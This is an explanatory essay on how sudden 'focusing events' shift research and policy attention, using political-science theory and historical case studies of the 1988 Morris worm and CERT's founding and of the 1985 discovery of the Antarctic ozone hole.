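# How sudden events turn fringe research concerns into mainstream priorities

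## What a focusing event is and how its effect on a research field can be tested

A focusing event is a sudden, relatively rare event that reveals actual or possible harm and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. Earthquakes, oil spills, plane crashes and terrorist attacks are the usual examples. Political scientists use the idea to explain why governments take up some problems and not others, and why a concern that specialists have studied for years, to little effect, can become a priority within months.

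Research on coronaviruses has surged after two focusing events. When the coronavirus disease SARS spread out of China in 2003, publications on coronaviruses rose by about 500% within a year and then fell almost as quickly, according to the bibliometric survey *Coronavirus*. By 2017, papers on the SARS virus were down to 400 or 500 a year, according to *Bibliometric Analysis of International Scientific Production on Pharmacologic Treatments for SARS-CoV-2/COVID-19*. *COVID-19 as a Research Dynamic Transformer* reports that after COVID-19 emerged, researchers published 50 times as many articles on coronaviruses between January and August 2020 as in the whole of 2019. The reasons for studying these viruses had been in print since SARS, but Kagan, Moran-Gilad and Fire (2020), in *Scientometric trends for coronaviruses and other emerging viral infections*, found that researchers had studied the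 earlier coronavirus outbreaks less than they had studied other viruses.

People tell similar stories about other fields. The Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988, is supposed to have done this for computer security. The 1985 report of a hole in the Antarctic ozone layer is supposed to have done it for atmospheric chemistry, and a 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a score used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, for the study of fairness in algorithms. AI safety, meaning research on preventing harm from AI systems, may have had such an event when the chatbot ChatGPT was released in November 2022, or it may have gained acceptance slowly through its publication record. Choosing between these accounts requires a definition of a focusing event, a theory of how such events work, and tests that could support either account.

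### How a problem reaches a government's agenda

The term "focusing event" comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who interviewed people working on health and transport policy and published his conclusions in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon wanted to know how a problem gets onto the agenda, the set of problems officials are paying serious attention to at a given time. In *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Signé (2026) traces Kingdon's answer to a 1972 model of organisations in which people look for problems that fit their solutions as well as solutions to their problems.

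Kingdon described three largely independent streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream contains proposals, which analysts, academics and advocates develop and refine. The politics stream contains elections, the strength of the parties, pressure from interest groups and the national mood as politicians perceive it. Change becomes possible when the three meet, which happens when people are paying attention to a problem, a workable remedy is available, and those in power have a motive to adopt it. Kingdon called this short period a policy window. He called advocates "policy entrepreneurs" if they have invested in a proposal, whether inside or outside government, and use the window to present it as the answer.

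The remedy usually has to exist before the window opens, because attention tends to move to another problem before anyone can develop one from scratch. Many windows close with nothing done. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) gives the example of the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, well before the official commission had investigated how the attacks succeeded. The American right had wanted many of the act's provisions for years, and rather little of its content came from the attacks themselves.

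Reaching the agenda also doesn't guarantee that a policy will be adopted. Signé describes later versions of the theory that split the window into an agenda window, which yields a proposal or a commitment, and a decision window, in which politicians bargain over whether to enact it. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis count 334 articles that applied Kingdon's framework between 2014 and 2022, and repeat an older complaint that scholars use its terms without agreeing on what they mean.

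### Birkland's definition, and why he speaks of "potential" events

Kingdon used "focusing event" for three different things: a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, and a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, wrote a stricter definition in 1997 that kept only the crisis or disaster.

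Under that definition, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reproduces, a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm, or shows that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community of interest. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

Suddenness matters partly because it lets the people responsible answer blame by saying that nobody could have foreseen the event. Rarity matters because a field that constantly sees such events learns little from one more. The concentration of harm explains why air crashes, which kill many people in one place at once, get more attention than road deaths, although flying is safer. The phrase "community of interest" extends the definition beyond geography, so that harm to the users of a computer network, for example, can count. Simultaneous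 discovery has the most direct political effect, because an industry or agency that would rather handle a problem quietly loses the chance to do so once everybody hears of it together.

These conditions are strict enough to exclude COVID-19. DeLeo, Taylor and their co-authors checked the pandemic against each one and found that it was rare and harmful but not sudden, at least as seen from Washington, and not confined to any area. Officials and the public also didn't learn of it at the same time. American health agencies were setting up emergency procedures in the first week of January 2020, but widespread press coverage began only in February and March. COVID-19 still went on to dominate both Congress and the news. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, treat it as a "creeping" crisis, in contrast to "fast-burning" ones such as the September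 11 attacks.

So an occurrence can fail the definition and still take over the agenda. Some events also have every feature on the list but change little, which is why Birkland speaks of "potential" focusing events. Nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw. Its effect can be judged only from what follows, and Birkland looked for effects over the two years after each event. It is important to check first whether an event has the features of a focusing event, and then, as a separate step, whether it led to any change. Calling an event "focusing" merely because change followed would make the theory true by definition.

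### Gradual evidence and fading alarm

People also notice problems through indicators, measurements that show a problem growing gradually, such as an unemployment rate or a count of disease cases. Officials can watch an indicator for years without acting, and Kingdon thought that problems often need an extra push. Indicators and events can overlap. DeLeo and colleagues point to the swine flu of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014, when case counts rose so fast that they affected governments much as a disaster would. The ozone hole is also hard to classify because the startling discovery was itself a measurement.

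Sudden events and gradual problems produce different patterns in research output. *Quantifying the evolution of a scientific topic* (2015) covers more than 9,500 publications that mention Chernobyl, the site of the 1986 nuclear accident. The yearly counts peak at anniversaries of the accident, most visibly the tenth, twentieth and twenty-fifth. Research on poverty, which has no anniversary, shows no comparable peaks.

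*Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes how public attention to a problem rises and fades. Anthony Downs saw that Americans' interest in the environment had grown much faster than the environment itself had changed, and he proposed an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. In the first, experts or interest groups may be worried, but the public is not. In the second, a dramatic series of events, or something else, alarms the public, which is also confident that society can solve the problem quickly. In the third, people realise that a solution would require money and changes to arrangements that benefit millions of them. Smog, for instance, comes largely from cars that their owners want to keep driving. In the fourth, interest declines as people grow discouraged, feel threatened or get bored, and usually a newer problem is entering its own second stage. In the fifth, the issue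 gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

Downs thought that only some problems follow this course. The most likely ones hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting enough in themselves to hold an audience. When public attention fades, an issue does not return to where it began, because agencies and programmes founded during the alarm nearly always survive, as the Office of Economic Opportunity did after the public lost interest in the War on Poverty.

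Downs offered this as an observation, without measurements. Peters and Hogwood (1985) supplied some in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, coding 2,071 cases in which US federal organisations were founded, replaced or abolished between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where they could compare activity before and after that decade, it averaged 66% higher afterwards. Five areas is a small sample, and organisational change is an imperfect sign of concern, but the result fits Downs's claim that attention falls after its peak yet stays above its earlier level.

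Attention in some research fields rises and falls in a similar way. Kagan and colleagues found that researchers study emerging infections heavily after an outbreak and far less once health authorities contain the disease. *A Computational Map of the Disaster Mental Health Research Landscape* (2026), which covers 5,614 articles, shows a sharp rise in studies of epidemics after 2019, followed by a decline toward their earlier level. But the mechanism may be quite different from the one Downs described, in which the public loses interest when it learns how much solving the problem would cost. Researchers may leave a virus after its containment because they no longer have the patients, the grants or the urgency. A rise and fall in papers is therefore weak evidence that a field is going through the issue-attention cycle.

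### Carrying the theory over to research fields

All of this theory is about governments. Kingdon wrote about the US Congress, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis survey newer extensions to parliaments, authoritarian states and the European Union. Applying the theory to a research field extends it further and requires some adaptation.

The problem stream clearly corresponds to the hazards that researchers already know about. The policy stream corresponds to the papers, methods, experts and proposed remedies that existed before the event. The politics stream fits worst, because funders, editors, reviewers and hiring committees decide what a discipline will study, rather than a legislature. They decide separately and at different speeds, so there may be no single moment when a window is open.

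There is some evidence that outside shocks move research. In *The geopolitics of knowledge*, Vorobeva, Lenormand and colleagues (2026) tracked each discipline's share of the world's publications over five decades. The shares normally drift slowly, but three breaks stand out, in 1987, 2002 and 2020, which the study links to Chernobyl, the September 11 attacks and COVID-19. Of its two measures of year-to-year change, the Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much output shifted between disciplines, while the tree-Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far apart those disciplines are in the classification of knowledge. After 2003 the divergence soon returned to normal, but the distance took years, because the fields that had surged were far in the classification from those that had led before.

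Some of the three links are more convincing than others. The 1987 break appears mainly in countries that lay in the path of the fallout or had strong nuclear research, which makes Chernobyl a plausible cause. The 2002 break covers more than forty countries, and the disciplines driving it included signal processing, computer networks and electrical engineering. Vorobeva and colleagues attribute it to defence funding, citing a long rise in such funding among wealthy countries. But the spread of the internet could have affected the same disciplines at about the same time, and we can't tell from the timing alone which had the larger effect.

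Coles, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026) applied the idea of focusing events to research more directly in *Faster alone vs. further together*, where they timed researchers' responses to 25 crises, from Hurricane Katrina to the release of ChatGPT. They searched for publications that used each crisis's name and found about 1.5 million in all. For ChatGPT, they counted 111,646 in the three years after its release and virtually none before 2022.

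That is an enormous response, but it is weak evidence on whether events redirect research. Coles and his co-authors wanted to measure speed cleanly, so they picked crises with new names and checked beforehand that use of each name grew steeply around the right date. A sample chosen for its growth cannot show how often events produce growth. Also, a word coined in 2022 cannot appear in a paper from 2019, even if that paper is about the same worry. To find out whether a concern was new, one has to search for terms researchers already used before the event.

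### Researchers, governments and the public

Legitimacy is the acceptance of a concern as worth serious work. Researchers, governments and the public can each grant it independently. At the start of Downs's cycle, experts are alarmed about a problem the public ignores. For governments, Peters and Hogwood describe an "initial hurdle of legitimacy" that an issue faces only the first time officials consider it, because by the next time an agency exists whose core business is that issue.

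*During Disaster* shows that newspapers and Congress can respond differently to the same outbreak. DeLeo and colleagues compared disease cases with mentions in the *New York Times* and in the *Congressional Record*, which publishes statements made in Congress, over 103 quarters. The 2014 Ebola epidemic coincided with a statistically clear rise in newspaper stories but no clear rise in congressional mentions. Avian influenza showed the opposite pattern. Using only one source to measure attention in general would have missed the rise for one of these diseases.

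Attention can be selective within an issue, too. Signé reports a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that public discussion of AI's economic side on social media shaped what Congress paid attention to. Discussion of AI's ethical implications did not, even though policymakers' own interest in AI ethics was growing.

Each audience therefore needs its own evidence. Papers, grants, conference programmes and academic posts show acceptance among researchers, while hearings, new agencies and laws show acceptance by governments. Opinion surveys are the best measure of public acceptance. Press coverage can substitute for them, but it is unreliable where editors and readers care about different things. The audiences also influence one another. Government money draws researchers into a field, and once the field has a respectable publication record, officials have experts to call when something goes wrong.

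### Four tests of an event's effect

When a field gains acceptance around the time of a striking event, four questions help to decide how much the event contributed. Did the change come after the event? Was it larger than the earlier trend would have produced? Can the steps from the event to the change be traced? And would the change probably have come without the event?

Checking dates can show that a change began before the event credited with causing it. Birkland, drawing on the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, points out that the closed circle of officials who had promoted American nuclear power had broken up by 1974, and that a stricter system of regulation was already replacing it. Many people nonetheless believe that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused the industry's collapse. Dating a change in research is harder, because papers take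 months or years to write and publish. Work on a substantial experimental paper that appears a month after an event almost certainly began before the event. Coles and colleagues also found that solo authors responded to crises about 100 days sooner than teams did, so the response to a single event is spread over time.

Comparing a field's growth with its earlier trend guards against crediting an event with growth that would have happened anyway. *Coronavirus* notes that publications on biomedical topics usually grow exponentially, and a field that was already growing quickly will have a record year after almost any event. If a field published 100 papers in the year before an event and had been growing by 40% a year, the earlier trend predicts 140 papers the next year. If 200 appear, 60 are left to explain. Measuring the field's share of all papers, instead of the raw count, removes the growth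 that all fields have in common. The result still depends on the baseline, which may be little better than a guess for a young field with only a few years of data before the event.

The path from an event to a change consists of documents, money and people, such as a grant programme whose founding text cites the event, a dataset that later papers reuse, or an official who commissions a new body in response. The policy path from the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska is clear, since the spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Where no such record survives, the pattern of the response can help, as the list of countries affected in 1987 does for Chernobyl. Recollections are less reliable because people who lived through a turning point have usually told the story many times.

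Nobody can know for certain what would have happened without the event. Partial evidence can come from a comparable field or country that had no event, from how long the deadlock had lasted, and from how fast opinion was already moving. The *Exxon Valdez* spill looks important by this standard because Congress had been stuck for a long time. The case of September 11 is more mixed. Specialists already knew about the method of attack and most of the aviation security measures that Congress took up afterwards, but Congress might not have enacted those measures without the attacks. An event may bring forward by five years a change that was already coming, or it may lead to the adoption of a proposal that would otherwise never have passed, and the two look identical in the following year. They are hardest to tell apart where prior research was strong, since a well-prepared field is better able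 to use an event and also more likely to have succeeded without one.

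## How an accident created an institution: the Morris worm and CERT, 1988

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the internet. Morris later said he had wanted to gauge the size of the network and meant no harm, according to Dark Reading's *The Morris Worm Turns 30*. By the next morning the program had slowed machines at most major American research centres. About two weeks later DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had built the original network, set up a team to handle such emergencies.

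The worm fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event unusually well. It struck overnight, nothing like it had happened on that scale, and it harmed a definable community, the network's users. Reporters were calling the affected laboratories by the start of the next working day, so officials could not deal with it quietly.

People credit the worm with the creation of the emergency team known as CERT and with the acceptance of computer security as a serious research subject. Its role in creating CERT is very well documented, but there is much less evidence for its effect on research.

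### Twenty years of military research

Computer security had been a field for about twenty years by 1988, and the armed forces had paid for most of it. CERIAS's *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023), by the Purdue computer scientist Eugene Spafford, traces the field to the Ware Report, which a Pentagon task force completed around 1970, and its successor, the Anderson Report. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published design principles that Spafford still recommends. Two of them are that a system should check every request for access and that it should give each program only the access it needs.

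The field also had a government institution, the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA). The centre published the Orange Book, criteria for grading computer systems by how strictly they controlled access to data, and a companion Red Book for networks. A 1987 law had divided responsibility for government computers, giving the NSA the classified systems and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) the unclassified ones.

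Military money strongly influenced what researchers studied. In *One View of A Critical National Need* (1997), Spafford described a field devoted largely to machines that could hold secrets at several levels of classification without leaking them to users with lower clearances. He joked that under Cold War doctrine one could blow up the computers and shoot the users, so long as no data reached the enemy. Journals and conferences grew up to publish work on these machines and had little room for anything else. The military even discouraged research in some areas, fearing that academics would stumble on ways into government systems.

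Someone who wanted to protect ordinary university computers therefore had poor prospects. Spafford told the magazine Computerwoche that his advisers had seen "no future in applied computer security research".

Self-copying programs were already a known hazard. GAO's *Internet Computer Virus*, a June 1989 report by Congress's auditors, lists several from the two years before the worm. One of them, the "Christmas Tree" program of 1987, displayed a holiday greeting, mailed itself onwards and reportedly reached computers in more than 130 countries. Denning (1988) had finished a NASA-funded paper on computer viruses that March. But GAO found that DARPA, NIST and the National Computer Security Center, which all sponsored a good deal of security research, had none aimed specifically at viruses. The center knew about viruses mostly from simple examples on personal computers.

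### How the worm spread

A worm is a program that spreads over a network without human help, though officials in 1988 mostly used the word "virus". Morris's worm could reach a new machine in four ways. It could use a debugging feature left switched on in a common mail program. It could send a second program more text than that program had room for, so that the excess overwrote part of the memory and let the worm take control. It could guess passwords by trying users' own names and a list of common words. Once inside a local network, it could also exploit a feature that let users of one machine log in to neighbouring machines without a password.

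The worm did its damage by accumulating on machines; it deleted no files and stole no information. The program checked whether a machine already had a copy, but the check had a bug, so new copies kept arriving and running alongside the old ones. Each copy used processor time to guess passwords and look for more targets, until the machine had little capacity left for its users. An operator could kill the copies, but other infected machines would soon send more unless the operator also closed the security holes that let the worm in.

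The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 machines, often described as a tenth of an internet of about 60,000. GAO traced the figure to someone applying an estimated 10% infection rate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to the whole network. The "tenth of the internet" was therefore an assumption in the calculation, though people now repeat it as a result. MIT was not a typical site either. The worm ran on only two makes of computer, and their share varied from site to site. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly put the total between 1,000 and 3,000.

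The cost estimates are even rougher. The same researcher suggested between $100,000 and $10 million, and only a few sites had calculated their own losses, such as $72,500 at NASA's Ames laboratory. Nobody had the job of collecting such figures. The true total matters little to CERT's history, because officials acted within days and without a reliable count.

### From the first infection to CERT

The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) is the best record of the response and gives an hourly chronology in Eastern time. Cornell noticed the program at about 5 p.m. on Wednesday 2 November, and Stanford and the RAND Corporation followed at 9 p.m. By 4 a.m. the program had reached roughly 1,000 machines.

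On Thursday, university programmers did most of the work. The University of California, Berkeley, which distributed the vulnerable version of the Unix operating system, posted a repair for the mail program by 6 a.m. Luckily, experts on that system were in town for a workshop. Spafford started a mailing list so that people fighting the worm could share information. Communication was still poor. A warning that somebody at Harvard posted in the early hours took 26 hours to reach MIT, partly because many sites had disconnected to protect themselves. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had no Unix expert, received contradictory advice and couldn't tell which repair to trust.

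Berkeley posted the second repair around midnight. By Friday morning, programmers there and at MIT had each taken the worm apart and worked out what it did, and by that evening it had almost disappeared. At a Pentagon press conference on Friday afternoon, DARPA's director, Raymond Colladay, said the agency had left some protections out of its research network because of their cost. According to the Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (1988), he had begun a study that day and expected network security to play a more active part in DARPA's research.

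On 8 November more than 75 people from government, industry and universities met at the National Computer Security Center and agreed unanimously on eleven recommendations. The first was to set up a central coordination centre where site managers could report computer problems and find solutions. Another was to stay on good terms with what the proceedings call the "old boy network" of computer scientists, who had beaten the worm with little help from government staff.

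Also on 8 November, two DARPA officials, William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, sent Colladay a memo proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team". Scherlis (1988) set out the plan in *Account of the 2 November 1988 internet virus*. The team would coordinate the response to emergencies, check rumours of new viruses and give people a place to discuss prevention. A small permanent staff would call on leading programmers, whose appointment as associates would be an honour.

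CERT, the Computer Emergency Response Team, closely followed this plan. GAO's list of its functions nearly matches the memo's, including the handling of rumours. DARPA placed CERT's five-person coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh, and more than 100 specialists agreed to be on call.

Mid-November 1988 is the best date for CERT's founding, though sources differ because they mark different steps. GAO gives that date, and the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) supports it. The team behind the report met on 14 November, and its memo, which officials cleared on 18 November, mentions a prototype centre that the Software Engineering Institute was already starting for DARPA. DARPA (1988) announced CERT in a press release dated 13 December, and Dark Reading dates its opening to early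 1989.

### Why DARPA could act so quickly

DARPA could act without seeking permission, and it needed no new law or organisation. It had built the network's core and already worked closely with the affected researchers, and the Software Engineering Institute was an existing federally funded centre.

The worm had also made the lack of coordination obvious to everyone involved. Users hadn't known whom to tell, there was no emergency plan, and several laboratories had unknowingly duplicated each other's work. Less than a week after the outbreak, two separate groups proposed much the same solution on the same day.

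CERT was also cheap. It had five staff, and DARPA expected to fund it for perhaps three to five years, until its users valued it enough for other funding to appear. It could recommend action but not order it. Kingdon's point that a remedy usually has to exist before a policy window opens applies only loosely here. Nobody had planned CERT in advance, but the experts already worked together informally, and DARPA had responded to a rumoured virus in May 1988 that turned out to be a hoax. Scherlis and Squires wrote that many of the procedures DARPA followed in November came from that episode.

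After the Morris worm, GAO, Congress's auditor, recommended that the president's science adviser coordinate an interagency group to oversee security across the whole internet, because no single agency was responsible for it. The record of recommendations in GAO's *Computer Security* (1989) lists this one as closed and not implemented, because the adviser's office did not intend to follow it and was waiting for legislation on a new national network. The worm drew the same attention to both proposals, but CERT needed only one funder to agree, while the interagency group needed several agencies to give up some independence.

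There is strong evidence that the worm led to CERT's creation. CERT was founded soon after the outbreak, and dated memos document the steps in between. Earlier alarms had produced nothing similar. In 1986 a German hacker broke into American systems, and some of the operators refused to believe it when told. The May hoax prompted much defensive activity but no permanent team.

It is hard to say how long CERT would have taken to appear without the worm, but a fast-growing network would probably have needed such a team within a few years. Intruders broke into several internet sites by other means that November and December. The Department of Energy began setting up its own response centre in February 1989, and by 1997 such teams had an international association.

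### Whether the worm made security research mainstream

Purdue University's *Purdue professor led Worm research that began cybersecurity work* (2018) credits the worm with changing how government, business and academia viewed cybersecurity. Spafford told Computerwoche that "suddenly a whole lot of people realized" that security built for closed mainframes no longer suited the systems in use.

The Morris worm was a kind of failure that researchers had mostly neglected. The Orange Book dealt chiefly with secrecy, and the worm revealed no secrets. Scherlis and Squires thought it would probably have spread even among computers whose core software met the book's highest grades, because the faulty programs ran outside that core. Strict controls would have kept users' files safe, but the machines would still have slowed down. The worm gave researchers a vivid reason to study whether systems stay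 available as well as keep secrets.

The worm also prompted discussion. *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine, devoted its June 1989 issue to it. In *Computer Viruses*, a National Computer Security Center technical report published that month, Tinto (1989) called the debate since November "especially brisk". Scherlis and Squires urged faster investment in secure systems in their memo, and the Pentagon's review team asked the NSA and DARPA for more research. These were requests, though, and Downs's cycle would predict a burst of discussion whether or not anything lasting follows.

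Applying the four tests properly would require yearly counts of security papers, grants and academic posts from well before 1988. The available figures begin too late to measure how much the worm increased the field's growth, but they show how small the field still was years afterwards.

In his 1997 paper, Spafford counted the security PhDs awarded over five years by the four American universities with recognised security centres. There were 16, about 0.3% of the roughly 5,500 computing PhDs awarded in the United States and Canada over the same period. Only three of the 16 graduates took academic jobs. The true share of security PhDs was higher because other universities produced some too, but these four were the leading centres. The fourth had opened only in November 1996. Spafford also wrote that the authorities had acted on few of the recommendations in *Computers at Risk*, a 1991 National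 Research Council report.

The figures had barely improved by 2001. Spafford, in *Statement of Eugene H. Spafford*, told the House Science Committee that 23 universities, including some of the country's best-known programmes, had together graduated 20 security PhDs in three years. Excluding two universities with large grants, their security faculty averaged $105,000 each in annual research funding, enough for some equipment, travel and a few students. A new NIST programme with $5 million to award had funded nine of 133 proposals, and the Senate had already eliminated its funding for the following year.

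William Wulf, the president of the National Academy of Engineering, gave similar testimony at the hearing. He estimated that 100 to 200 people were doing serious security research, according to Nextgov's *More cybersecurity study 'crucial'* (2001). He also said that no funding agency had ever considered basic research on computer and network security its responsibility, according to Route Fifty's *More money is needed for cybersecurity, researchers say* (2001). If he was right, the field still had no permanent sponsor nearly thirteen years after DARPA's promise of November 1988.

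Both men were asking Congress for money and had reason to make the shortage sound severe. Spafford's proposals in 1997 would have cost $20 to $25 million a year, some of it for centres like his own. His graduate counts also depend on the definition of security, and he admitted that even specialists could not agree on one. Still, he became known for analysing the worm, so he had more reason than most to exaggerate its effect, yet his recollections suggest the effect was limited. In the 2023 retrospective he wrote that until the late 1990s many people did not consider security a valid field of study. He often met this attitude among academics and heard that it had come up when Purdue considered him for tenure.

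The worm did not make security research mainstream within ten years. A slower effect through individual people is plausible, but it is hard to separate from everything else that happened to the internet in the 1990s. Ron Gula, who later founded the security company Tenable, was in high school in 1988 and told Dark Reading that published accounts of the worm drew him to the subject. Spafford's laboratory at Purdue concentrated on ordinary computers instead of military ones, which was the kind of research the worm had shown to be missing, and by 1997 it was the largest of the four centres.

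### The commercial internet and the flaws that remained

The biggest of those other changes was the growth of online commerce. In 1988 the internet probably connected fewer than 100,000 machines, most of them at universities, laboratories and military sites. By 1997 it connected several million, and companies were starting to sell things over it. Spafford observed that the newest research dealt mainly with encryption for online shopping and with firewalls, which filter the traffic entering a network. Businesses needed both, and neither was a response to the worm.

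Employers' behaviour also fits this explanation. In 1996 and 1997, companies offered new PhDs from Spafford's laboratory almost $100,000 a year, when an assistant professor could expect about $67,900 for twelve months' work. By then there was clearly demand for security specialists, but it came from industry, and the salaries drew graduates away from the universities that might have trained more of them.

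Congress did not act on research until after the September 11 attacks. Spafford and Wulf testified to the House Science Committee a month later, on 10 October 2001. In April 2002 Strawn testified for the National Science Foundation on a Cyber Security Research and Development Act (*Homeland Security and the Technology Sector*, 2002), which became law on 27 November 2002 (House Science Committee, *Cyber Security Research and Development*, 2003). The date of the first hearing and the title of Strawn's session suggest that terrorism created this opportunity, fourteen years after the worm. Researchers used it to present arguments that Spafford had already published in 1997.

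Later figures are somewhat better. Government Technology's *Guarding Information* quotes Spafford complaining that American universities produced fewer than 100 cyber-security PhDs a year, about 15 of them from Purdue. Purdue's share alone was more than twice the annual total from all 23 universities around 2000.

The worm changed engineering practice even less than it changed research. More than a month after the outbreak, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied fixes for the two holes it had used. Berkeley had released a fix for a different hole, in a file-transfer program, in October 1988, but over the next two months intruders used that hole to enter Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which had just spent days fighting the worm. Many sites had tightened their security by July 1989, when the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses* reported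 on a congressional hearing about the remaining weaknesses.

The worm exploited a memory error called a buffer overflow. In 1997 Spafford complained that companies were still building it into new systems, and in 2023 he was still finding it in current lists of software flaws. Ignorance can't explain why the error persisted, because programmers had known about such errors since the 1970s. Spafford told Dark Reading that the worm "reinforced things we already knew".

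These flaws could have survived even if researchers took security seriously, since a respected field can still fail to change what companies sell. Spafford's explanation in 2001 was economic. A company that spent longer making its software safe would reach the market after its competitors, and software licences commonly disclaimed all liability for faults. CERT could warn users about a dangerous program, but it could not make the vendor fix it.

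## How a measurement made a predicted harm visible: the ozone hole, 1985

In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone layer above Halley, their Antarctic research station, was about a third thinner in spring than it had been in earlier decades (*Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*; Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985). Ozone is a form of oxygen, and the small amount of it in the stratosphere, 10 to 50 kilometres up, absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty restricting the industrial chemicals that destroy ozone. *Power of Publication*, by the publisher of *Nature*, tells the popular version of the story, in which the findings "made the world take action".

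In 1974, two chemists predicted a loss of ozone. Governments signed a first ozone treaty, the Vienna Convention, in March 1985. The Halley paper came out that May, but newspaper readers did not see a picture of the hole until November. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists announced the decisive evidence that industrial chemicals had caused the hole. The hole clearly redirected research and later helped to tighten the protocol, but participants and historians still disagree about whether it brought about the protocol in the first place.

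### A disputed theory with serious backing

The chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), had seemed ideal since their invention around 1930 because they were cheap, stable, nonflammable and nontoxic. By the mid-1970s manufacturers were putting them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and using them to clean electronics, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*.

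CFCs threaten the ozone layer because they are so stable. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, argued that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down or washes them out, so they drift up into the stratosphere and stay there for decades. Radiation eventually splits them and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom then takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen, and loses it to a loose oxygen atom, after which the chlorine can react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy over 100,000 ozone molecules this way. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, of the University of Michigan, had proposed such a chain reaction in 1973 while studying rocket exhaust, but they knew of no large source of chlorine at that height. Molina and Rowland identified CFCs as such a source.

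Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, told the US Senate that the theory had caused a "firestorm of criticism and controversy" among scientists and businesses (*The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, 2005). CFC producers, and the European, Japanese and Soviet governments that sided with them, argued that substitutes did not exist or would cost too much. The sceptics also had a fair point about the evidence, since thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and the computer models' forecasts changed with each refinement.

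But concern about the ozone layer was never fringe. Benedick (2001) recalls in *Science, Policy, and Environment in the 21st Century* that so many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays between 1976 and 1978 that the domestic market collapsed before any regulation took effect. González and Zaelke (2025), in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, also list consumer boycotts among the reasons for the ozone layer's recovery. In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health, so the agency did not need proof. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, and The Foreign Service Journal (2010) notes that some Nordic countries did the same. IISD's history mistakenly puts the American ban after the discovery of the hole in 1985, which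 makes the hole look more influential than it was.

Officials kept working on the problem after the public lost interest. The UN Environment Programme adopted a plan for ozone research in 1977 and decided in 1981 to draft a treaty. Morris (2021), in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, reports that a petition by the environmental lawyer Alan Miller compelled the EPA to plan for ozone protection well before the science was certain. In 1984 about 150 scientists from several countries began an assessment of the stratosphere that ran to nearly 1,100 pages.

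In the early 1980s, the best models suggested that CFC production at the rates of the time would destroy only 2 to 4% of the ozone layer by the end of the twenty-first century, according to *The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole* by Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist who helped find the hole's cause. Even a loss that small would mean more skin cancer, so governments signed the Vienna Convention, which called for more research but set no binding limits. In Kingdon's terms, the experts and the proposed remedy were in place before any policy window opened.

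### What the Halley record showed

British scientists had measured ozone at Halley since 1956 with a Dobson spectrophotometer, an instrument that records the ultraviolet light reaching the ground. They used these readings to calculate how much ozone was overhead in Dobson units (DU), where 100 DU equals a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick. The normal October value between 1956 and 1975 was about 300 DU.

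Even that figure had been a surprise. Gordon Dobson, who designed the instrument, expected about 450 DU in the Antarctic spring because Arctic stations recorded that much, and he first suspected a fault. When the same pattern returned a year later, he concluded that a vortex of winter winds persists over the South Pole well into spring and keeps ozone low until it breaks up in November. People have since quoted Dobson to argue that the hole existed in 1956 and that CFCs cannot have caused it. The British Antarctic Survey replies that the hole is the loss below Halley's normal 300 DU, a baseline known only from those early years of data.

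Jonathan Shanklin joined the survey in 1977 and inherited a backlog of handwritten readings. As he tells it in UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, he set out before an open day in Cambridge to reassure visitors that spray cans and the exhaust of the supersonic airliner Concorde were doing no harm. He compared the latest ozone values with those of a decade or two earlier, expecting them to match, but they did not. Working through the backlog, he found that spring ozone had been falling systematically since the late 1970s. The survey estimates that the October average has dropped by about 3% a year since 1976. In October 1983 it fell below 200 DU for the first time.

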